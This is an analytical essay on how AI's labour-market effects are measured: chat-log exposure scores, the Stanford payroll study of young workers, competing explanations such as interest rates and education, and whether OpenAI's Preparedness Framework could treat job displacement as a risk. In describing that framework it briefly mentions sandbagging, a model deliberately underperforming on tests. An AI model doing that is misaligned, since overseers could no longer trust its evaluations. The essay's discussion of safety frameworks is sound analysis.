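Much of the disagreement comes from matching conversations to tasks without knowing the user's occupation. In OpenAI's data, 15.1% of use was classified as editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Lawyers and researchers often edit, but O*NET treats their editing as part of drafting a legal document or writing up a study. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupational scores built from chat logs, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate.

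That verdict may be somewhat harsh on Anthropic's data. A few very large categories lower the correlations. When tasks are compared by rank instead, the correlation between Anthropic's data and the survey is 0.57. The comparison also used Anthropic's data from March 2025, before the June 2026 changes. The survey, for its part, can't capture work that a company has already moved to an automated system with no employee involved, which may be the most important kind of use for displacement.

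Unlike the logs, the survey includes people who don't use AI, so it can show how shallow adoption is. Most occupations have a fair number of users, but no task has an adoption rate above 70%. The task itself explains only about 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it. Accounting for differences between individual workers raises that to 44%. Two paralegals with the same duties may use AI very differently, and a single score for paralegals doesn't capture that difference.

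### Whose work is in the logs

A developer's usage data reflects its customers, who are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation occupations account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

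Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis of US employment from 2015 to 2024 with ten usage-based scores. The largest estimated loss of employment was 1.9 times the smallest. A rise in exposure of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations' scores vary) was estimated to lower employment by 0.12 percentage points with Anthropic's first consumer data and by 0.22 with its latest. When they built observed exposure from business instead of consumer traffic, the estimated effect changed from negative to positive, but the positive estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

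New products also seem to shift the scores. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quartile of Anthropic's exposure ranking. Anthropic launched Claude Code in that period, and Yin and Ogut think changes in who was using Claude explain the movement better than gradual improvements in its models. A government watching the index might have concluded that software work was rapidly being automated when the main change was that more programmers had become Anthropic customers.

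Yin and Ogut propose adjusting the scores so that each occupation counts according to its share of the workforce. This weakens the link between observed exposure and official job projections from 0.70 to 0.38 points of growth per standard deviation. It also changes which jobs look most exposed, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

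The adjustment probably goes too far. If programmers use Claude heavily because it does much of their work, an early indicator should capture their large share of conversations. Yin and Ogut themselves find that occupations overrepresented in the logs tend to be those where workers report more AI use. But their other results don't depend on the adjustment. When they replaced observed exposure with workers' own reports of AI use, occupations with more use had faster projected growth, by 1.67 points per standard deviation. The official projections therefore provide little validation for any kind of usage data.

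Another of their checks found that, for six of the ten measures, employment in more exposed occupations was already following a different trend from employment in less exposed ones before ChatGPT's release. Some of what looks like an effect of AI may therefore have begun earlier, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend might have predicted it without the scores.

### Shares without totals

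Usage reports mostly give shares of total use, which can mislead because a task's share can fall even as people use AI for it more. Suppose people have 1,000 conversations a day with an AI product, 100 of them about bookkeeping. A year later they have 4,000 a day, 300 of them about bookkeeping. Bookkeeping use has tripled, but its share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%.

Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, an October paper, work out how little such ratios can prove. They tested an index published by OECD.AI, the AI policy observatory of the OECD, and not Anthropic's. That index compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills with growth in all hiring on LinkedIn, without giving either number. If it rises where employment falls, AI may be displacing workers. But it also rises when a downturn cuts other hiring more than AI hiring,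 and some outside event may affect AI hiring and employment at once. The relationship that a researcher measures is a sum:

measured relationship = business-cycle effect + displacement + common shocks.

Bertamini and colleagues prove that any measured relationship, positive or negative, is compatible with any amount of displacement, including none, because one equation can't determine three unknowns. If the publisher released the underlying counts, researchers could remove the business-cycle effect, but common shocks would still confound the result.

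Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, does release its records, so the problem is visible there. Between June and August 2024, Claude models' share of the comparisons fell from 34.6% to 16.4% because new models had joined. Their win rate against the same opponents, adjusted for which Claude models were competing, hardly changed.

The critique applies to anyone who reads a change in Anthropic's conversation shares as a change in how much work AI does. Observed exposure is probably less vulnerable, because a task well above the minimum level of use still counts as covered if its share falls somewhat. Bertamini and colleagues also set a higher standard than an early indicator has to meet, since an indicator only has to predict job losses, not identify their cause. But if an index predicts employment mainly because both follow the business cycle, its predictions will fail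 once AI affects employment more than the cycle does.

### Developers measuring their own effects

Anthropic and its competitors sell the products whose effects on jobs they measure. This gives them conflicting incentives, since low estimates of displacement may reduce pressure for regulation, while high estimates of what AI can do may impress customers and investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which is much more alarming than what the company's economists have found so far.

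Developers seem less likely to falsify usage data than to make convenient choices about what to count. OpenAI's Ronnie Chatterji said that most people use ChatGPT to complement their own decisions, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), but OpenAI's 2025 study left out business accounts. Iscenko and colleagues at Google report finding no evidence that AI is about to cause massive displacement of white-collar work. Their data leave out paid API use and Google's coding agents, and Anthropic's API traffic suggests that automation is most common in this kind of use. They state these omissions openly and urge caution, but they would have been unlikely to find evidence of coming displacement in such data even if it existed.

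Anthropic has a better record of publishing unwelcome results. In its *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study, people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic has also studied itself as a possible leading indicator for other employers. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August, interactive AI agents were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Few companies resemble Anthropic, and a growing company can hire as many junior people as before even if their share of hires falls. Still, a company trying to hide displacement would not have volunteered these findings.

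Anthropic says in the June edition of its index that usage data "only carries so much information" and that AI's impact will show up in employment and productivity as much as in its own logs. It defends the index by arguing that AI will probably affect jobs first where it does the most work. Massenkoff and McCrory call their paper a first step and say that other usage data could go into the same formula. They have made their scores public, which allowed Yin and Ogut to criticize the scores in detail.

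Outsiders can rework the published scores, but they can't check how Claude classified the conversations behind them. They also have no guarantee that the data will remain available, since official GDPval scores have disappeared. Bertamini and colleagues found that two copies of the OECD.AI index gave figures with opposite signs in at least 81 of 208 cases. They ask publishers of activity indices to label each version and release the counts behind their ratios. For usage data, the equivalent would be monthly counts by task and type of use from every large developer, classified the same way, perhaps by a statistical agency. Researchers could then use them to distinguish changes in how much work people give to AI from changes in which company they buy it from.

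## The Stanford payroll study and the dispute over its cause

Exposure scores and usage data are evidence about jobs only when compared with employment records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison so far, using records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. It finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers since ChatGPT's release. Few critics doubt that these workers are struggling. The dispute is over how much AI contributes and whether the pattern extends beyond ADP's clients.

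### What the payroll records show

The study follows firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues match job titles to occupations, then sort the occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure scores. About 30% of workers have no recorded job title, so the researchers fill the gaps from the same person's earlier or later records where they can. They also use a smaller sample of firms, observed since January 2018, to examine the period before the pandemic.

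Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment for young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment among those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

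The shortfall is small relative to the whole workforce. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, uses a similar ADP sample, in which workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of employment. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. A 21-point loss for that group equals about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in the national unemployment rate, especially if the young people who weren't hired found other work.

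By the same measure, the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a statistical model that compares workers within the same firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%. After the researchers improved how they assign occupations, that model's estimated decline for the most exposed fifth fell from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (roughly percent) under the original rules for which firms to include, and it is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8.

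The November 2025 version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), described the findings as large-scale evidence consistent with AI disproportionately affecting entry-level workers. The new version still finds them consistent with such an effect, but presents them as descriptive facts rather than estimates of what AI has caused. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the researchers write of whether AI is responsible, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

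### Fewer hires, mostly where AI automates

The gap comes from hiring of young workers, which slowed more in exposed occupations. Since 2022, firms in the sample have hired fewer people and lost fewer people at every age. Departures of young workers slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so layoffs can't explain the gap. Pay has adjusted little, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses or equity, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

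Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sort occupations by Anthropic's usage data, which separate automating from augmenting use. When they include automating, augmenting and total use in a single calculation, only automating use is associated with fewer jobs for young workers. Each additional standard deviation of automating use is associated with a fall in employment of about 10% for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4% for those aged 26 to 30, and close to zero for those over 40. Augmenting use has no clear relationship with young workers' employment and is associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

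Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, because higher interest rates wouldn't obviously have a larger effect on occupations in which people hand whole tasks to Claude. The evidence is suggestive, but it depends on matching chat logs to occupations, and the matches are often wrong. The researchers also find that employment among the most exposed young workers fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the highest Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. Those states may also have more technology and finance jobs, which other shocks have affected.

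One possible reason for the age difference is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates know, and bad at what people learn from experience. To test this, the researchers had a language model rate more than 7,000 job titles for how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on experience. When the researchers account for the share of people in an occupation who have degrees, only the finding for older workers holds.

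### Interest rates and the months before ChatGPT

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the rate increases explain the young workers' troubles better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their evidence is independent of the company. They analyzed 238 million online job postings and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year.

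They also find it implausible that AI had an effect so quickly. Almost half of the decline that the original study reported among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this, firms would have had to reorganize their work around an unreliable new chatbot within about six months, before OpenAI offered a version for large companies.

Rate rises could hit exposed occupations hardest because many of those jobs are in the sectors that Iscenko and Curto Millet regard as most sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Vacancies in exposed occupations also fell more in the slump of early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

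Their explanation of why only the young fall behind is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor fire anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds leave the 22-to-25 group and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because each gains as many people from below as it loses at the top. A general hiring freeze would therefore look as if employers were cutting junior jobs in particular. Consistent with this explanation, postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

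This arithmetic can explain how the gap opened, but it can't by itself explain why the gap is still there. Nearly everyone who was between 22 and 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026. The effect of a short hiring freeze in 2022 would have mostly disappeared from the figures by then, so hiring of young people must have stayed low. The Stanford researchers add that the rate at which workers age out of the group hasn't changed much. They find similar gaps among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree, where people usually start work earlier.

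Morgan Frank, who led the study of exposure scores and unemployment from 2010 to 2020, also found evidence of an early decline with a new group of co-authors. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) uses unemployment insurance records to October 2025. People in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim benefits than those in occupations such as construction. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and stopped shrinking soon after ChatGPT came out. The paper's model shows a large and highly significant "AI effect" if exposed occupations are assumed to respond to interest rates in the same way as others, but AI exposure after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more once the model allows for a different response.

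That is a good reason not to treat ChatGPT's release as a clean before-and-after experiment, but the claims data are poorly suited to detecting the effect reported in the payroll study. New graduates who aren't hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and the records sort workers into only 22 broad groups. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, and found that people who graduated in 2021 or later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates had. Those gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release. The profiles stop at the end of 2024, so they can't show whether the cause changed as models improved.

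Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded to the interest rate argument by adjusting for an existing estimate of how strongly each occupation reacts to rate changes, which left their result almost unchanged. This response is only partly convincing, because the estimate comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, such as construction. The researchers admit that it may therefore miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

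Their better reply is that the gap kept growing after rates had stabilized and then fallen. In the longer sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020. That gain was gone by about November 2022. If the decline were only a reversal of the pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

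SIEPR reports that after the Stanford researchers added controls for the rival explanations, young workers' losses weren't notable until 2024. By then models were better and more firms had adopted them, so an AI effect would be more plausible. It is reasonable to think that other forces started the decline and AI may have prolonged it. A general hiring slowdown could also have contributed. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, which would be hardest on people who don't yet have a job.

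### Education and remote work

Adjusting for education weakens the result more than adjusting for interest rates does. The table shows the change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. Each row adjusts for another difference between occupations.

| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
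|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for education removes half of the gap in one sample and more than two-thirds in the other. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but both are imprecise. In the sample that starts in 2018, the fully adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

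Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the estimates shrink after adjusting for education. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their schooling, in which case the smaller estimates are closer to AI's effect. Or AI may replace the knowledge that degrees certify, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

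Comparing jobs with similar levels of education helps a little in identifying the cause. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Poor schooling among graduates can't explain this gap. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell generally and differed only slightly by exposure. A young graduate's prospects seem to depend more on being in a graduate occupation than on how exposed that occupation is.

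Remote work is another possible cause, because junior staff learn less when their colleagues are at home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that it accounts for the falling share of junior people among new hires in AI-exposed jobs. When the Stanford researchers ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's records and included both factors, the link with AI exposure became stronger and the link with remote work faded. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, so the answer appears to depend on which data are used.

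### National surveys, Denmark and Yale

The ADP sample overrepresents manufacturers, large firms and exposed occupations, and has very few firms with under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth lagged the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the survey, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

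The gap in professional, information and financial services is similar in the two sources, at 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The sources differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, while ADP's records show a small decline. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may explain part of this difference. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey is 4.7 points.

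The decline among young office workers is probably real, but multiplying 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs wouldn't give a reliable estimate of national job losses, because some of those whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found similar jobs at newer or smaller firms outside the sample. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records, which cover far more employers. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, some of the trends in Tucker's study may also have begun before ChatGPT, after adjustments.

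Danish data, unlike ADP's anonymous records, make it possible to compare employers that promote AI with those that don't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. Their first study, as Iscenko and Curto Millet summarize it, found precise zero effects on earnings and hours, and no change in job creation or destruction at workplaces that adopted AI. Young Danes in exposed jobs had lost ground, much as young Americans had, but AI adoption didn't explain it.

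A second round of Danish data, published in 2026, extends the finding to a period of much heavier use. Frank and colleagues report that chatbot use had become nearly universal in workplaces that supported it but still had no measurable effect on earnings. According to SIEPR, workers were spending their time on different tasks, but their employment and hours hadn't changed. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect the losses to be greatest at the employers that encourage its use, and in Denmark they aren't. This is the best evidence against an AI explanation, but it isn't decisive, because employers that don't promote AI may still hire less if they expect to need fewer people, and their staff may use chatbots anyway.

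Comparisons between American firms have produced conflicting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study of résumés and job postings by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. SIEPR cites another study, in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted business AI products. Firms that buy AI differ from those that don't, and a growing company may be more likely to buy it, so neither result establishes how adopting AI affects employment.

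In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale report that the mix of occupations across the whole US labor market stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings notes elsewhere that the mix changed at about the same pace as it did after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025) describes the troubles of young workers as "lightning strikes" rather than "house fires".

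The Budget Lab's 2026 update again found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. A follow-up by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn accounted for other differences between occupations and found the same, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. These results are compatible with the payroll study, which also finds no economy-wide displacement. The household survey that the Budget Lab uses is too small to follow 22-year-olds in particular occupations, so it can't confirm or refute the disputed part of the payroll study.

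### Customer service as a check

Customer service is a useful test because it ranks high on the main exposure measures. It is in the top fifth of the 2023 exposure scores and second in Anthropic's observed exposure. According to SIEPR, employment in ADP's sample has fallen among young customer service representatives and held steady or grown among older ones.

Even so, a high ranking doesn't necessarily mean large job losses. SIEPR also describes a study of a large call center in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices, but not among the most skilled agents. By the demand arithmetic, a 15% gain would eliminate about 7% of jobs if the price elasticity of demand were 0.5.

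The study also makes it hard to attribute the employment losses among young representatives to this kind of AI, because an assistant that helps novices most should make them more attractive to hire. The losses would fit better with chatbots that answer customers directly, or with causes other than AI.

### Stanford's aggregate indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the payroll results every month as part of its AI Economic Indicators. The project also collects surveys of AI adoption, some of which recently showed a fall in use at work. It tracks 12 economy-wide statistics for signs of "transformation", meaning explosive growth in which machines increasingly replace labor. These statistics include productivity growth, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

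To rate each statistic, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates the range of values that would be likely if the statistic had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation.

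In May 2026, two of 12 statistics showed strong evidence of economic transformation, three showed mild evidence and seven showed none. In the latest published reading, from July 1, two showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) finds no decisive evidence of transformation. Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct signs, are both neutral.

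Even the two strong ratings are little evidence of an effect from AI. They are for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, both of which had been rising for years. Because the method compares them with a flat level from 2010, a statistic that continues an old upward trend can get the top rating. By chance alone, a fifth of the 12 statistics, or two to three, would be rated mild or strong.

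The tracker is better suited to confirming job losses than to predicting them. None of its statistics counts jobs, and the lab chose direct measures of economic change over speculative leading indicators. Large-scale displacement of workers might well raise capital's share of income, but only after people had lost their jobs.

### Which measures came first

A measure could have warned of the decline in young workers' employment only if it was published in time. The table compares the main measures by date.

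| Measure | First published | State of the decline by then | Ranks occupations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 exposure scores | March 2023 | Under way, with most still to come | Yes |
| Anthropic's usage data | February 2025 | Well established | Yes |
| GDPval | September 2025 | Gap had reached about 15% | Weakly, for 44 occupations |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Gap had reached about 15% | No |
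| Observed exposure | March 2026 | Gap above 15% | Yes |

Only the 2023 scores came early enough to have predicted much of the decline. Usage data explain the pattern better because they separate automating from augmenting use, but Anthropic collected them after the decline began. Researchers could still test how well they forecast by checking whether the occupations with the most automating use in early 2025 account for the gap's later growth from 15% to 19%. The payroll study instead measures change over the whole period from November 2022.

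The 2023 scores ranked occupations in roughly the right order for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations and about 30% of the most exposed. A forecast of growth in the first group and decline in the second would have been right for about two-thirds of these occupations. But a 23-year-old accountant and a 45-year-old accountant get the same score, so the scores could not show that only young workers would do worse in exposed occupations. The ranking has so far been of little use for workers over 30.

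No measure gave a size or a date in advance. Nobody could have derived a 19% shortfall by mid-2026 from the 2023 scores.

Simple baselines would have predicted the decline well. A forecaster who knew only which occupations employ many graduates would have anticipated much of it, as the education adjustment shows. Extending the existing trend would also have worked. Between mid-2020 and November 2022, young workers in the most exposed fifth lost about 13 points relative to the least exposed, or a little over 5 points a year. At that pace they would have lost another 19 points by June 2026, and they actually lost about 18. Few people would have made that forecast, because the earlier fall looked like the end of a pandemic boom, but the exposure scores haven't been shown to predict the decline any better than the trend does.

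The payroll records might serve as an early warning if the pattern among young workers later appears among older ones. After three and a half years there is little sign of this, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees a weaker version of the pattern among workers up to 34. Part of that may be the same cohort aging, since someone who wasn't hired at 23 may still be missing from the occupation at 26. The gap among workers in their late twenties would show that the pattern was spreading to experienced staff only if it grew by more than this aging explains.

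## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its five criteria

A developer could set a capability threshold for paid work without being able to forecast job losses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest published account of which risks warrant such a threshold. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Labor displacement is plausible, probably net new, and could be severe. It meets the other two criteria less clearly, because no existing test tracks it closely and governments could in principle compensate the people it hurts.

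### How the framework works

OpenAI published the second and current version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its most serious thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have released a replacement since, and its *Path to Astra*, from September 1, 2026, still applies the 2025 version. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal compliance in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

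OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". It most closely watches three kinds of capability, which it calls Tracked Categories, and sets two levels for each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

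| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
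| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a given capability level. Experts can then investigate further. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee.

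On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In response, it paused some work, including two weeks of training. Axios reported that later that month it was still holding back its largest planned training run. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards.

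OpenAI also has five Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. They include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and helping to create nuclear or radiological threats. Labor displacement is neither a Research Category nor a Tracked Category. OpenAI says it will develop tests and more detailed accounts of the danger in the Research Categories, and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

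### Plausible

A risk is plausible only if there is "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI makes possible. Displacement meets this criterion because AI could become able to do the work, firms could reorganize around it, and demand might not grow enough to keep everyone employed.

OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in a workforce plan that "some jobs will disappear". In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for the company, Richmond (2026) estimates that 18% of US jobs, or about 27 million, are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% are in occupations that may shrink but will still need people. Richmond stresses that these categories aren't forecasts of job losses, but says that concerns about broad displacement remain important.

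The criterion requires only that a pathway exist, so displacement meets it even though the pathway runs through the decisions of many employers. OpenAI's other categories also depend on people's choices, since someone has to decide to build a weapon or attack a network.

### Measurable

OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Because the tests need only track potential, they don't have to predict whether the harm will occur. OpenAI uses tests of biological knowledge that cover the steps from planning an attack to releasing the agent, even though they can't predict whether anyone will commit an attack and there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to check them against. It would therefore be inconsistent to reject a test of paid work only because it can't forecast layoffs.

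Job loss is also harder to track because greater AI capability can raise or lower employment. A model that gives better help with pathogens makes an attack easier, other things equal, but one that gives better help with accounting could increase or reduce the number of working accountants, depending on demand.

To estimate the price elasticity of demand, Richmond asked GPT-5.4 how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if its price fell by 10%. The estimate is about 0.8 for home health aides and is highest for occupations such as graphic designers and software developers. It has almost no correlation with exposure to AI. If the estimates are right, a capability score is a very poor guide to whether demand will protect jobs. But they are a language model's guesses and may be wrong. For teachers, GPT-5.4 gave 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites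 found 0.72.

OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few missed dangers. Richmond's results suggest how many false alarms a test based on exposure alone would raise. Occupations in which AI could do much of the work hold 54% of US jobs. Only a third of those jobs are at high risk of automation, and more than a fifth are in occupations that could grow. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), the web page that accompanies the report, says that knowing which jobs AI can perform is "not enough to predict what will happen to workers". Neither text is about the Preparedness Framework, but both are evidence from OpenAI that exposure scores would fail this criterion.

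GDPval is the company's best candidate for a test. OpenAI's researchers presented it as an early indicator of AI's economic relevance, not as a safety threshold, and OpenAI doesn't use it as one. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% had no consequences under the Preparedness Framework, whereas a similarly high score on a test of biological capability could have delayed the model's release.

GDPval would probably be a poor threshold because it covers so little of each occupation's work. Tests of whether AI can do a whole job without a person could come closer to the criterion, since growing demand protects workers less once AI can do all the work. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test using its own staff's work are partial versions of such tests, but they cover only a few kinds of work.

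OpenAI already defines one danger partly by whether AI can do a job. A model would reach the Critical level for self-improvement if it either works as a superhuman research scientist (which OpenAI labels a leading indicator) or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months (a lagging indicator). Similar indicators for accountants could be a test of whether AI can do their job and a measure of their employment. The link between capability and harm would be weaker, though, because OpenAI can use an automated researcher as soon as it has one, whereas an automated accountant affects employment only after thousands of firms adopt it.

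### Severe

This criterion requires a plausible scenario of severe harm, as OpenAI defines it. AI could plausibly cost workers hundreds of billions of dollars. If US employers spend roughly $16 trillion a year on wages and benefits, a 1.25% loss would be $200 billion, the smallest amount that "hundreds of billions" can literally mean. With about 160 million employees, average compensation would be $100,000, so that loss would be equivalent to two million average jobs disappearing for a year. It could also come from lower pay without layoffs.

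OpenAI's definition doesn't say over what period to count the damage, which can determine whether a loss qualifies as severe harm. A 1% loss that lasts two years adds up to $320 billion. The shortfall among young workers in the Stanford payroll study equals about 0.9% of the jobs in its sample. If the same were true of the whole country, which national surveys don't support, it would amount to about 1.4 million jobs. If those jobs paid $60,000 a year and none of those people found other work, the lost pay would be about $86 billion a year. That isn't severe harm when counted annually, but it could be if it continued for three years and the losses were added together.

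Lost wages are less clearly "economic damage" in OpenAI's sense. If AI makes goods cheaper, some of what workers lose goes to customers, including other workers. Suppose AI that costs $40 billion a year to run takes over work for which employers were paying $200 billion a year. Customers and business owners then gain $160 billion a year between them. The table shows the overall result, assuming displaced workers' new pay equals the value of what they produce.

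| What displaced workers do next | Their own loss | Net effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Find no work | $200 billion | $40 billion loss |
| Find work at half their old pay | $100 billion | $60 billion gain |
| Find work at their old pay | None | $160 billion gain |

Even if the workers stay idle all year, the net damage is only $40 billion, a fifth of the lowest figure that qualifies as severe, although the gross damage does qualify. OpenAI doesn't say which measure it means. The distinction matters less for a destructive cyberattack, because most of the victims' losses aren't savings for anyone else.

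Neither gross nor net losses seem like the right measure by themselves. Counting all gross losses would make an ordinary successful invention a severe harm, since new products routinely take income from the people who made the old ones. If only net losses counted, millions of people could be impoverished without any recorded damage, provided others gained more. OpenAI doesn't appear to treat deaths that way, since its definition doesn't subtract the lives that AI-designed medicines save from the lives that AI-designed weapons take. A reasonable compromise would be to count the income that displaced workers have not recovered after a year or two. Displacement could still be severe by that measure, but it would take considerably more than two million lost jobs, because many of those workers would find new ones.

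### Net new

A risk is net new if, without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at the same scale and cost using the tools available in about 2021. Technology was putting people out of work long before then, for example in the textile industry.

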